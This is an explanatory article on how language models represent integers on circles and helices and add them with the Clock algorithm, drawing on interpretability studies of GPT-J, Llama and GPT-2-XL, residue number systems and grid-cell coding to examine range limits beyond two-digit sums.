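# Range limits of periodic number encodings in multi-digit and out-of-distribution addition

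## What is a periodic number encoding, and how does it add?

A periodic number encoding represents an integer by its position on one or more circles, much as a clock face represents the hour. Each circle has a period T. The number n sits at the angle 360° × n/T, with coordinates (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)), so n and n + T share the same point. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 7, 47 and 107 coincide, and the angle gives the last decimal digit. On a circle of period 2, the angle only separates odd from even. Each cosine and sine pair is a Fourier feature. It preserves only the remainder of n after division by T, which is called the residue and written n mod T.

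Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, hold small integers partly in this form. The circles appear in the models' internal activations after they are trained to predict text, without anyone having built them in. Since 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, have argued that some models also add with these circles by combining the angles of the two numbers, a method they call the Clock algorithm. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for it in general-purpose language models, based on sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. Researchers disagree on whether the same method could work for larger numbers, long carries, or sums longer than any in a model's training data, and much of the disagreement is about details of the encoding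 that can't be tested with two-digit sums.

### Tokens, layers and ways of looking inside

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the vocabulary determines how a number is split into tokens. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has a single token for each integer from 0 to 361, Pythia-6.9B for each up to 557, and Llama-3.1-8B for each up to 999. These models split larger numbers into several tokens. Gemma-2-9B uses a separate token for every digit.

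All of these models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds two things to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each of an attention layer's heads (16 in GPT-J) copies information from earlier positions into a later one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons (16,384 per layer in GPT-J) takes a weighted sum of the entries in that position's vector and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

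In a prompt such as "47+38=", the two operands have their own positions, and the model produces the answer at the position of the equals sign. Attention heads must therefore bring both numbers to that position before the MLPs there can combine them.

Researchers use two main tools to look inside a model. One is the probe, a small regression or classifier trained to extract some quantity from the activations. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts like "8+5=", recorded the residual stream at the last token, and trained linear probes to predict sin(2π·13/T) and cos(2π·13/T) from it for every period T from 1 to 150. The probes worked reliably for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. This shows that the activations contain the circles, but not that the model uses them, since a probe can pick up information that plays no part in the output.

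Activation patching addresses that second point. Researchers run the model on a "clean" prompt, 47+38, and store its activation on the token 47. They then run it on a "corrupted" prompt, 12+38, and swap in the stored activation at one layer. If the logit for 85 rises, the activation carried information that the answer depends on, and the size of the rise (the logit difference) measures how much. Researchers can also swap in a fitted model of the activation, such as a set of circles with the correct angles. If the fit works almost as well as the original, it has captured most of what the rest of the network uses.

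### The helix

Circles alone are a poor guide to which of two numbers is larger. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore add a straight line. They model the residual stream of a number a as a matrix C applied to a short list of functions of a:

helix(a) = C · B(a)ᵀ

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)]

with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. That makes nine functions: the number itself and four cosine and sine pairs. The matrix C, which they obtain by linear regression, places those nine values in the model's residual stream (4,096 dimensions in GPT-J). With a single period the shape is an ordinary helix, a circle pulled out along a line like a spring. With four periods, four circles share one linear direction, and they call the result a generalized helix.

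Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly from data and partly by judgement. After the first layer, GPT-J's activations for the integers 0 to 360 have a Fourier spectrum with clear spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The low-frequency end is more crowded, and they chose period 100 there because its component is large and people write numbers in base 10. The spike at period 2 depends on the sample size, appearing with 360 numbers and vanishing with 361. They acknowledge this as a limitation of the Fourier analysis and rely on later causal tests to support period 2.

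The linear part comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For numbers a from 0 to 99, the first component is nearly linear in a, but it breaks sharply at 100. The paper gives this break as one reason for staying with two digits.

### Adding 47 and 38 by angles

Take each circle separately. The operands' angles add up, and full turns drop out.

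| Period | Angle of 47 | Angle of 38 | Angle of the sum | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | last digit 5 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | 85 |

On the period-10 circle, 252° + 288° = 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the angle for 5. On the period-100 circle, the sum is 306°, which represents 85 because 306/3.6 = 85. In exact arithmetic, the period-100 circle alone would be enough here. But adjacent numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the period-10 circle, so a slightly noisy vector can still give the right last digit when noise makes neighbours on the period-100 circle indistinguishable.

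This addition involves no carrying. 7 + 8 overflows the units column, but the extra ten is one full turn of the small circle, and the large circle adds the whole numbers at once.

A network stores cosines and sines, though, and has no direct access to angles. If it simply adds two points on a circle, it gets a vector that points halfway between them, which is the wrong direction. To reach the summed angle it needs the identities

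cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

where a and b now stand for the angles. On the period-10 circle, 47 is the point (−0.309, −0.951) and 38 is (0.309, −0.951). The cosine of the sum is then −0.095 − 0.905 = −1, the sine is −0.294 + 0.294 = 0, and (−1, 0) is indeed the point at 180°.

These identities multiply features of one operand by features of the other, which a linear map cannot do. Any network that runs the Clock therefore needs a nonlinear component that multiplies them, at least approximately. Finding that component in a real language model has turned out to be the hard part.

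The last step converts the summed angle into an answer. For every candidate c, the network computes cos(2π(a + b − c)/T) on each circle and adds up the results. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c and a + b fall on the same point of the circle. With equal weight on the four circles, 85 scores 4 and its neighbour 84 only about 1.1. But 75 scores about 3.8 because it falls on the same point as 85 on three of the four circles. This is consistent with GPT-J's tendency to make errors of exactly 10.

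### From modular arithmetic to language models

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) first described the algorithm in a much smaller network, a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, the network had to output the remainder of their sum after division by 113. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized these quickly but failed on the rest, and it started to get the unseen pairs right only after around 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump called grokking.

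By that point the network was running the procedure described in the last few paragraphs, which Nanda and colleagues called Fourier multiplication. The embedding turned each number into cosines and sines at a handful of frequencies, the attention and MLP layers formed the cosines and sines of the sum, and the output weights scored the candidate answers. A weighted sum of cosines at just five frequencies explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies, the loss (the measure of error in training) rose significantly. When they removed everything except those five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been mildly harmful noise.

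A periodic encoding is ideal for addition modulo 113 because the answers also wrap around: 60 + 60 is 7 modulo 113. In ordinary addition, wrapping around loses information. The network never had to handle a number outside 0 to 112, so its perfect score doesn't show whether the encoding would work beyond that range.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave the Clock its name and also found it a rival. They worked with addition modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the Clock. A near-identical network, in which they held attention constant, also placed the numbers on circles but combined them in another way, the Pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint of the two operands' positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre of the circle, so the network can identify the sum from the pair of "slices" into which the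 midpoint falls. Ordinary neurons manage this easily, because it takes only absolute values where the Clock takes products. The two methods give a candidate c these scores, with w for the frequency of the circle:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b lie on opposite sides of a circle, their midpoint is the centre, so the extra factor is zero and the Pizza network gets no information about the sum from that circle. Using several circles mostly fixes this. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when cut down to one circle and 91.4% with three, compared with 100% for the Clock network with three.

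Whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza depends on how much of the computation attention does compared with the linear layers, and the switch between them is sharp. Many networks learned neither. By a fairly strict measure, 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained were circular, compared with 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. The rest arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in earlier work, one-layer MLPs learned about n/2 frequencies and one-layer transformers learned far fewer. Circles in a network's activations are weak evidence for the Clock in particular, because they fit the Pizza just as well.

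Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary addition in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a pre-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, because 520 is the largest number with a single token in its vocabulary. The model reached 99.74% accuracy on held-out sums. They then examined how each layer's output changed the logits of the number tokens and found two kinds of contribution. Some layers raised the logits of all numbers near the answer, in waves with long periods. Others raised the logits of all numbers with the right residue, in waves with periods close to 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers. A long-period wave is too broad to single out 108 and a short-period wave peaks in too many places, but their sum peaks at 108.

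To check that the waves mattered, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out:

| Filtered out | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | 99.74% |
| slow waves from attention | 99.12% |
| slow waves from MLPs | 35.89% |
| fast waves from attention | 78.36% |
| fast waves from MLPs | 98.10% |

As expected, removing the slow waves from the MLPs caused errors of 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit correct, while removing the fast waves from attention caused errors of less than 6. So in this model, the rough size of the answer comes mostly from the MLPs, and the modular part comes mostly from attention.

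The Fourier features came from pre-training. The same architecture, trained from scratch only on addition, developed none, reached 94.44% accuracy, and was often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 (124 million parameters) reached only 53.95% from scratch. With frozen pre-trained number embeddings and all other weights initialized randomly, it reached 100% on all five random seeds.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers as that paper and one more colleague, qualifies how much a Fourier spectrum can prove. It reports spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system examined, including older word embeddings, and even in the raw frequencies of number tokens in the training text. The team also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same data. The LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, but a linear probe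 could not recover n mod 10 from its embeddings any better than chance. On the transformer's embeddings the probe scored 85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Visible spikes are necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to work.

Fu and colleagues say researchers concluded too much from spectra in both the 2023 work on modulo 113 and the 2024 work on GPT-2-XL. That seems a little harsh, since both teams also deleted frequencies and saw performance drop. Still, it is fair to require that claims about how a language model adds rest on interventions.

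### Two-digit sums in three language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark meet that standard better than the earlier work on pre-trained models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so that the operands and the answers (198 at most) are single tokens in all three vocabularies. With a short instruction before the sum, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three were less accurate on larger operands. They mostly analyze GPT-J, which adds much less accurately than Llama but has simpler MLPs, whose neurons are easier to interpret.

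The main test of the helix is a patching experiment on the token of the operand a. Over 100 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, drawn only from sums that the model can do, they patched in the fitted helix and compared it with the real activation and with three other descriptions: the circles without the line, the first nine PCA components, and a ninth-degree polynomial in a. They repeated the comparison on five other tasks. These are the logit differences at the best layer, where higher is better:

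| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

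On addition, the helix recovers about 86% of the effect of the real activation, compared with 74% for PCA and 37% for the polynomial. PCA is a strong baseline because it uses the nine directions that capture the most variance, while the helix uses nine functions fixed in advance. Removing the straight line from the helix reduces its performance only slightly, so the circles account for most of its effect on addition within this range. PCA does better than the helix on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the small equation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that numbers in GPT-J probably have further structure that the helix doesn't capture.

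A flexible enough formula can fit almost anything, so the helix fit needs controls. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no causal effect. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat PCA in patching with the other 20%. Deleting only the helix directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole activation.

From there they divide the computation in GPT-J, whose 28 layers count from 0, into four stages:

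1. The model represents a and b as helices on their own tokens.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18, with some help from attention, produce the helix of a + b.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few attention heads turn that helix into logits for the answer.

Several measurements support this. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads restores 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of those 20 carry the helices of a and b, five write the helix of a + b to the output, and four do a mixture of both. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs restores 95% of the effect of patching all the MLPs. The MLPs' behavior also changes at the boundary between stages 3 and 4. Up to layer 18, their outputs increasingly resemble the helix of a + b and work mainly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the match gets worse and more of the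 output goes straight to the logits.

At some layers, the nine-parameter helix of a + b describes the last token's residual stream better than 27 PCA components do. The model doesn't have to represent the sum in the same format as the operands, and the fact that it does is the best reason to think that angles play some role in how it adds.

The finest-grained test is of single neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) are enough to complete 80% of the prompts when all others are held at their average value. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the input to each of these neurons with a formula of linear terms and cosines of a, b and a + b with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The formulas recover roughly 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs, which is good for such a rigid description but leaves the rest unexplained.

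In GPT-J, helices of a and b go into MLPs 14 to 18 and the helix of a + b comes out, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies the cosines and sines. They suspect the model uses the identity for cos(a + b), but say they do not know the exact mechanism. They also grant that a network could implement the low-level details in many ways, and cite the Pizza as an example. For GPT-J, then, "Clock" describes the format of the inputs and output better than it describes the mechanism, which no one has observed. It is also unsettled how models divide the work between attention and MLPs. Attention did most of the modular computation in Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, while the MLPs dominate in GPT-J.

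The evidence was also weakest for Llama-3.1-8B, the best adder of the three models. It has a clear helix on its operand tokens, but on the last token the helix of a + b has less causal effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect this is because of Llama's gated MLPs, which multiply two transformed copies of their input element by element, and think that Llama probably uses modified algorithms. The angle identities also require multiplication, so the gating could in principle either help a clock algorithm or replace it. In a blog post that accompanies the paper and shares its title, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash suggests that language models in general likely combine several algorithms.

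Feucht and colleagues have since partly explained how that same Llama model adds operands up to 100. They locate the addition in the layer 18 MLP, at the last token. Patching can change the two inputs separately immediately before this MLP and the result immediately after it. They identify 28 neurons there, around 0.2% of the layer, in clusters that each compute the sum for a different period. The model uses the same mechanism for calendar questions. When asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 14, represented on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and later converts it into February.

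They also steered the model by setting the Fourier features to the angles of a different sum. The answer changed to match, even on questions about months and weekdays, which were not used to train the probes. They had to enlarge the features tenfold to get this effect, which suggests to them that the features alone may not fully override the later computation. Even so, the evidence that Llama adds on circles is much stronger than it was in 2025.

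All of these sums involve numbers that fit in a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose this regime "for simplicity" and kept to two digits, even though Llama has single tokens for numbers up to 999. They expect models like Gemma-2-9B, which receive 47 as a 4 and a 7, to need additional algorithms to combine the digits into one number before it can be placed on a circle.

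## How large a number can a set of circles hold?

Two numbers land on the same point of every circle when their difference is a multiple of every period. The smallest positive difference that meets this condition is the least common multiple of the periods. In exact arithmetic, every integer from 0 to one less than the least common multiple therefore has its own pattern, and after that the patterns repeat.

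Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 to GPT-J. The least common multiple of these periods is 100, which is also the range of the period-100 circle by itself. The other three circles don't extend it because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 100, so two numbers that share a point on the period-100 circle also share a point on each of the others.

For 67 + 75, the angles on the period-100 circle are 241.2° and 270°. They add up to 511.2°, one full turn plus 151.2°, which is the angle of both 142 and 42. The two numbers also coincide on the small circles, because both are even, leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and end in 2. The Clock's last step therefore gives both the maximum score of 4. Of the 10,000 sums in the GPT-J test, 4,950 come to 100 or more. The model could not have reached 80.5% accuracy if it confused every one of those with a smaller number, so something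 non-periodic must separate them.

The straight line in the helix is the obvious candidate for separating numbers 100 apart. It wouldn't need much precision to do this, since two-digit sums stop at 198. The patching experiments don't settle whether it plays this role. Removing the line from the fit made little difference, but the fit replaced an operand, and the period-100 circle already distinguishes operands from 0 to 99. The line is also hard to isolate. Most components of the fitted helix point in nearly perpendicular directions in GPT-J's activations, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the line overlaps with the sine component of the period-100 circle.

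### What a longer period costs

A longer period T extends the range but puts neighbouring integers closer together on the circle. On a circle of radius 1, they are 2 sin(π/T) apart. This distance is close to 2π/T when T is large, so making the period ten times longer reduces the spacing to about a tenth.

Suppose noise shifts each of a point's two coordinates by a random, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the readout picks the nearest integer on the circle.

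| Period | Distance between neighbours | Typical error in the number | Chance of a wrong reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.618 | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.063 | 1.6 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 16 | 97% |

A larger radius would compensate, but a period-1,000 circle would need a radius of about 98 to space neighbouring numbers as widely as a period-10 circle of radius 1. In GPT-J, the fitted circles tend to get larger as the period increases. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a period-100 helix to the numbers from 0 to 99 that don't end in 3, then projected 3, 13 and so on up to 93 onto it. They report that 93 landed between 89 and 95, which suggests that the period-100 circle can place a number in the right area but not precisely enough to rule out 92 or 94.

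The small circles help, though, when a readout combines them with the large one. The numbers 42 and 43 are only 0.063 apart on the period-100 circle, but they are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle, and their distance over all four circles is 2.4. The closest pairs are then numbers 10 apart, which coincide on the three small circles and are 0.618 apart on the large one. The redundant circles therefore increase the smallest separation about tenfold. GPT-J's mistakes fit this geometry, since 45.7% of its wrong numeric answers are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high.

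Adding a fifth circle of period 1,000 extends the range to 1,000 in the same way. The smallest separation is still 0.618, now between numbers 100 apart. A typical error of 16 on the new circle would be a problem if that circle had to separate neighbouring numbers by itself, but it does little harm when the circle only has to choose among candidates that differ by hundreds. Adding one circle per decimal place could keep extending the range without reducing the smallest separation.

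Anything else a vector stores can blur a circle, just as random noise can, if it varies along the same directions. This is why a Fourier spike doesn't guarantee readable remainders. Fu and colleagues prove this with a construction in which the embedding of n is the sum of two terms, A times the remainder and B times the number of complete periods in n. Increasing B leaves the spike unchanged but scatters the numbers that share a remainder until the groups overlap. Something similar happened in their LSTM, where the best ratio of between-group to within-group spread was two orders of magnitude lower than in the transformer. The distances in the table therefore mean little unless one knows how much the activations vary in the same directions for other reasons.

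### Residue number systems

Short circles can also produce a long range without a series of increasingly long periods. No two of the periods 7, 9, 10 and 11 share a factor greater than 1, so their least common multiple is their product, 6,930. Even on the most crowded circle, the one with period 11, neighbouring integers are 0.56 apart when the radius is 1.

A code that represents a number by its remainders in this way is called a residue number system. It rests on the Chinese Remainder Theorem: if no two periods share a factor, every combination of remainders belongs to exactly one number between 0 and the product of the periods minus 1. These four periods give 6,930 combinations for the 6,930 numbers from 0 to 6,929. Two numbers with the same combination would have to differ by a multiple of 6,930, which is impossible within that range, so every number has its own combination and every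 combination is used. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 share factors, so only 100 of their 10,000 combinations ever occur. For example, no number is odd on the period-2 circle and ends in 4 on the period-10 circle.

Here is the sum that confused the helix's circles:

| Period | Remainder of 67 | Remainder of 75 | Total | Remainder of the sum | Remainder of 42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
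| 9 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The combination (2, 7, 2, 10) belongs to 142 and no other number below 6,930. Two of the circles wrapped around during the addition, but no carry had to pass between circles, because the remainder of a sum depends only on the remainders of the two operands. The Clock could do this addition without modification by running once on each circle. Sums still wrap around, but at a higher limit of 6,930, so 6,900 + 100 gives 70.

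*Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (Kymn, Kleyko and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, built from long vectors whose entries are complex numbers of length 1, which are points on a circle. The system adds two numbers by multiplying their vectors entry by entry, since multiplying two such points adds their angles. The Clock needs this same multiplication, which nobody has isolated in GPT-J.

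### Getting the number back out

Reading a residue code is harder than adding in it. With r₇ for the remainder on the period-7 circle, and so on, the number is

n = (4950·r₇ + 1540·r₉ + 4851·r₁₀ + 2520·r₁₁) mod 6930

For (2, 7, 2, 10) the bracket comes to 55,582, and subtracting eight times 6,930 leaves 142. The large coefficients magnify small errors. If noise pushes the period-11 remainder one step too far, the result is off by 2,520. On a single long circle, the same noise would usually change a number to a nearby one.

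The remainders also don't directly show a number's size. The numbers 0 and 6,929 are at opposite ends of the range but one step apart on every circle. To tell which of two numbers is larger, a network has to do something equivalent to the whole calculation above. The last decimal digit is available immediately because 10 is one of the periods, but the tens digit depends on all four remainders.

A model that writes its answer as a single token can avoid most of this. It can score every candidate by its summed cosines, as in the last step of the Clock, and choose the highest. Kymn and colleagues call this codebook decoding. It requires a stored pattern for every possible answer, so the number of patterns grows in proportion to the range. Their alternative, a resonator network, repeatedly refines a separate guess for each remainder. For periods 7, 9, 10 and 11, it would need 37 stored patterns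 instead of 6,930. In their tests with two periods and vectors of 4,096 entries, it decoded with at least 95% accuracy over ranges of more than 2 million, and its performance declined gradually as they added noise to the angles. They designed this decoder by hand, so their results show what such vectors can hold but not whether a transformer would learn to read them. A model whose answer takes several tokens can't use a codebook with one entry per number and has to extract digits.

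### Range and error correction in grid cells

Neuroscientists have developed the theory of these codes in detail because rats seem to have one. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire when the animal crosses any point of a regular triangular lattice covering the floor. Neighbouring cells share a period, so together they give the rat's position only as a remainder, or phase, within that period. Experimenters measured periods from about 30 to 70 cm, but wild rats forage over distances of 100 m to 1 km.

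Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008), in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, calculated the range of positions that the combined phases can represent, treating position as one-dimensional for simplicity. Without noise, the five periods 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 give every integer from 0 to 1,007,759 a unique combination of phases, a slightly larger range than six decimal digits provide.

Noise can reduce the range drastically. Periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 cm repeat exactly only after 2,356.2 cm. But 108 cm from the start, all three phases are back within 1 cm of zero, so a readout that can't resolve 1 cm can't distinguish the two positions, which cuts the usable range by about 95%. Larger sets of periods tolerate noise much better. In the calculations of Fiete and colleagues, twelve periods between 30 and 74 cm still covered about 2,000 m at a resolution of 6 cm when each phase was known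 only to a fifth of its period. The range still grew exponentially with the number of periods, though more slowly than without noise.

Researchers dispute whether real grid cells work this way. The calculation assumes that the cells keep the same periods in spaces far larger than any where they had been tested. Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, instead propose a hierarchy whose range equals its largest period, much like the decimal ladder. A hierarchy need not have low capacity, since Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012) had already shown that nested periodic codes can reach exponentially fine resolution with unreliable neurons.

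A code with unused range can correct errors. Fiete and colleagues give the example of periods 15, 17, 19 and 22, whose product is 106,590 (the paper prints 62,985). If the rat never goes beyond position 250, any two of the circles identify its position and the other two are spare. Position 200 has remainders 5, 13, 10 and 2. If one of them is off by a single step, the four together give a position above 22,000. The large jumps that make decoding fragile therefore also make the error easy to detect, because the result is far outside the rat's range. The readout can then leave out one circle at a time. The answer falls between 0 and 250 only when the faulty circle is left out, and that answer is 200.

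In the *Supporting Information* to their *Nature Neuroscience* article, Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) compare this kind of code with a conventional one that uses the same number of neurons, each tuned to a single spot in the whole range. In one simulation, they encoded the brightness of every pixel in an image, from 0 to 255, and repeatedly added noise and decoded the result. After 20 rounds, the image was badly degraded under the conventional code but still close to the original under a code with 18 periods. The periodic code has this advantage only when the working range is much larger than the individual periods and much smaller than the full range.

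Two other points from Sreenivasan and Fiete also apply to number encodings. The first concerns an earlier proposal to add a steadily rising signal to a periodic code so that a readout could tell one turn from the next, which is roughly what the line does in a helix. They argue that such a signal has too little resolution over a large range. They also acknowledge that their own readout needs neurons for every stretch of the range. If the conventional code gets that many extra neurons, the exponential advantage disappears, although they still estimate errors 40 to 50 times smaller with many periods for a range of 300 m.

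Distance is as hard to read from grid cell activity as a number's size is from its remainders. When two places are far apart, the similarity between their activity patterns is a poor guide to the distance between them. *Distance by de-correlation* (2025) reports that, in simulations, small irregularities among the cells make distances of up to several metres readable, but extending this range makes it harder to distinguish one distance from another.

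In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (2022), Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues extended the grid code from storing values to computing with them. Their decoder picks the candidate with the largest sum of cosines, as the Clock does. The cosines tend to agree for the correct candidate and average out to zero for the others, so with enough circles the correct one stands out at any level of noise. The number of circles needed grows exponentially with the variance of the noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite this work and suggest looking for similar error-correcting codes in language models. However, the theory assumes periods without common factors, so the periods they fitted to GPT-J are a poor match for it.

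### Adding along a line

A straight line never wraps around, so a model that added with its linear component alone would have no range limit of this kind. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this approach in GPT-J. They took the representations of 0 to 99 after the first layer, reduced them to 50 dimensions with PCA and fitted a line, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be a perfect fit). Then they added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on the line, and counted a sum as correct if the result was closer to the right answer's position than to any other. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

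A rough calculation shows why such a good fit does so badly. For numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, adding two such numbers raises the typical error to about 2.2. The sum then falls within the required 0.5 of the right answer about 18% of the time.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the test preliminary and interpret the circles as built-in redundancy against imprecise representations. The test doesn't rule out linear addition in GPT-J altogether, because later layers could sharpen the line before the model uses it. But it suggests that the line gives a number's approximate size and the circles give its exact digits. An error of 2.2 makes the last digit unreliable but is negligible compared with the difference of 100 between 42 and 142. With the same relative precision over the numbers 0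 to 999, the error of a sum would be about 22, and the line would still identify the right turn of the period-100 circle about 97% of the time. Over 0 to 9,999, the error would be about 220, too large for the line to identify the turn reliably.

Four circles hold 100 numbers with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, but 6,930 with periods 7, 9, 10 and 11, so periodicity alone does not make the range small. How much of that range a network can use depends on the noise in its activations and on whether its readout can turn angles back into digits.

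## Does the encoding continue past 99 in trained language models?

Addition does not break down at 100 as long as every number is a single token. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, gave open models sums of two numbers from 1 to 499, which kept all answers below 1,000. Llama 3 8B got 0.24% of them wrong and Llama 3 1B 2.58%. Only the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, did much worse, at 22.21%. These error rates don't show whether the encoding continues past 99, because a correct answer could come from circles with longer periods, from separate digits or from something else.

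### The break at 100

GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100, the clearest sign of a change in the encoding. The numbers from there up to 360 continue from a different place, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different space.

A jump along one direction is not enough to show that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space. If GPT-J added a fixed vector to every three-digit number to mark its length, the first component would jump in the same way and all the circles would stay intact. In a fully different space, GPT-J would encode the last digit of 147 along different directions from the last digit of 47. Fitting a helix to the numbers below 100 and patching in its predictions for the numbers above would test this, but the paper contains no such experiment.

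The Fourier spectrum doesn't show whether the same encoding continues past 99 either. Its spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 were computed over the numbers 0 to 360, which suggests that three-digit numbers have periodic structure too. But Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged the spectrum over all of the model's dimensions, so the spikes would appear even if two-digit and three-digit numbers used separate sets of directions.

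The transform also measures only periods that fit a whole number of times into the sample, which probably explains why the spike at period 2 vanishes with 361 numbers. A period-2 pattern then falls exactly halfway between two available frequencies, while periods 5 and 10 fall much closer to one. Period 100 doesn't fit evenly either, and the nearest available periods are about 90 and 120. A circle of period 1,000, the next power of ten, could not show up because 361 numbers cover only about a third of a turn.

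Llama-3.1-8B has single tokens for numbers up to 999, enough for a full turn of that circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found weak evidence for the Clock in this model, and Feucht and colleagues found stronger evidence, but neither result covers operands above 100.

### Errors of exactly ten

More than half of GPT-J's wrong answers to two-digit sums are still numbers, and nearly three quarters of those are off by exactly 10, more often too low than too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered two explanations. The model might miss a carry while building the helix of the sum, or it might build the right helix and misread it.

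A missed carry turns 47 + 38 into 75. This can only happen when the units digits add up to 10 or more, as they do in 45% of all the sums in the test. If missed carries caused the errors of −10, almost all of those errors should come from such sums. A chi-squared test, which checks whether two properties occur together more often than expected by chance, found no significant excess of these sums among the errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that this falsifies the carry explanation. The result is stronger evidence than most non-significant results because an increase from 45% to nearly 100% would be easy to detect in more than 400 errors. Missed carries also can't produce answers that are 10 too high.

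To examine the readout, they used the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the model's output weights to show which tokens the component favours. The 693 neurons that account for 80% of the direct effect on the logits typically raise and lower the logits of number tokens periodically. The final logits are also periodic, most often with 10 as the strongest period, so the numbers 10 below and 10 above the right answer also get high scores. The logits usually slope downwards from small numbers to large ones, which slightly favours the lower of the two and would explain why errors of −10 are more common.

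Their argument that the same slope causes GPT-J to make more mistakes on large operands is less convincing. A constant slope gives the candidate 10 below the correct answer the same advantage whether the sum is 40 or 180, so the slope would have to get steeper as sums grow to explain the extra mistakes. Large operands also tend to have three-digit sums, which GPT-J may handle less well. No intervention on the readout separates these explanations.

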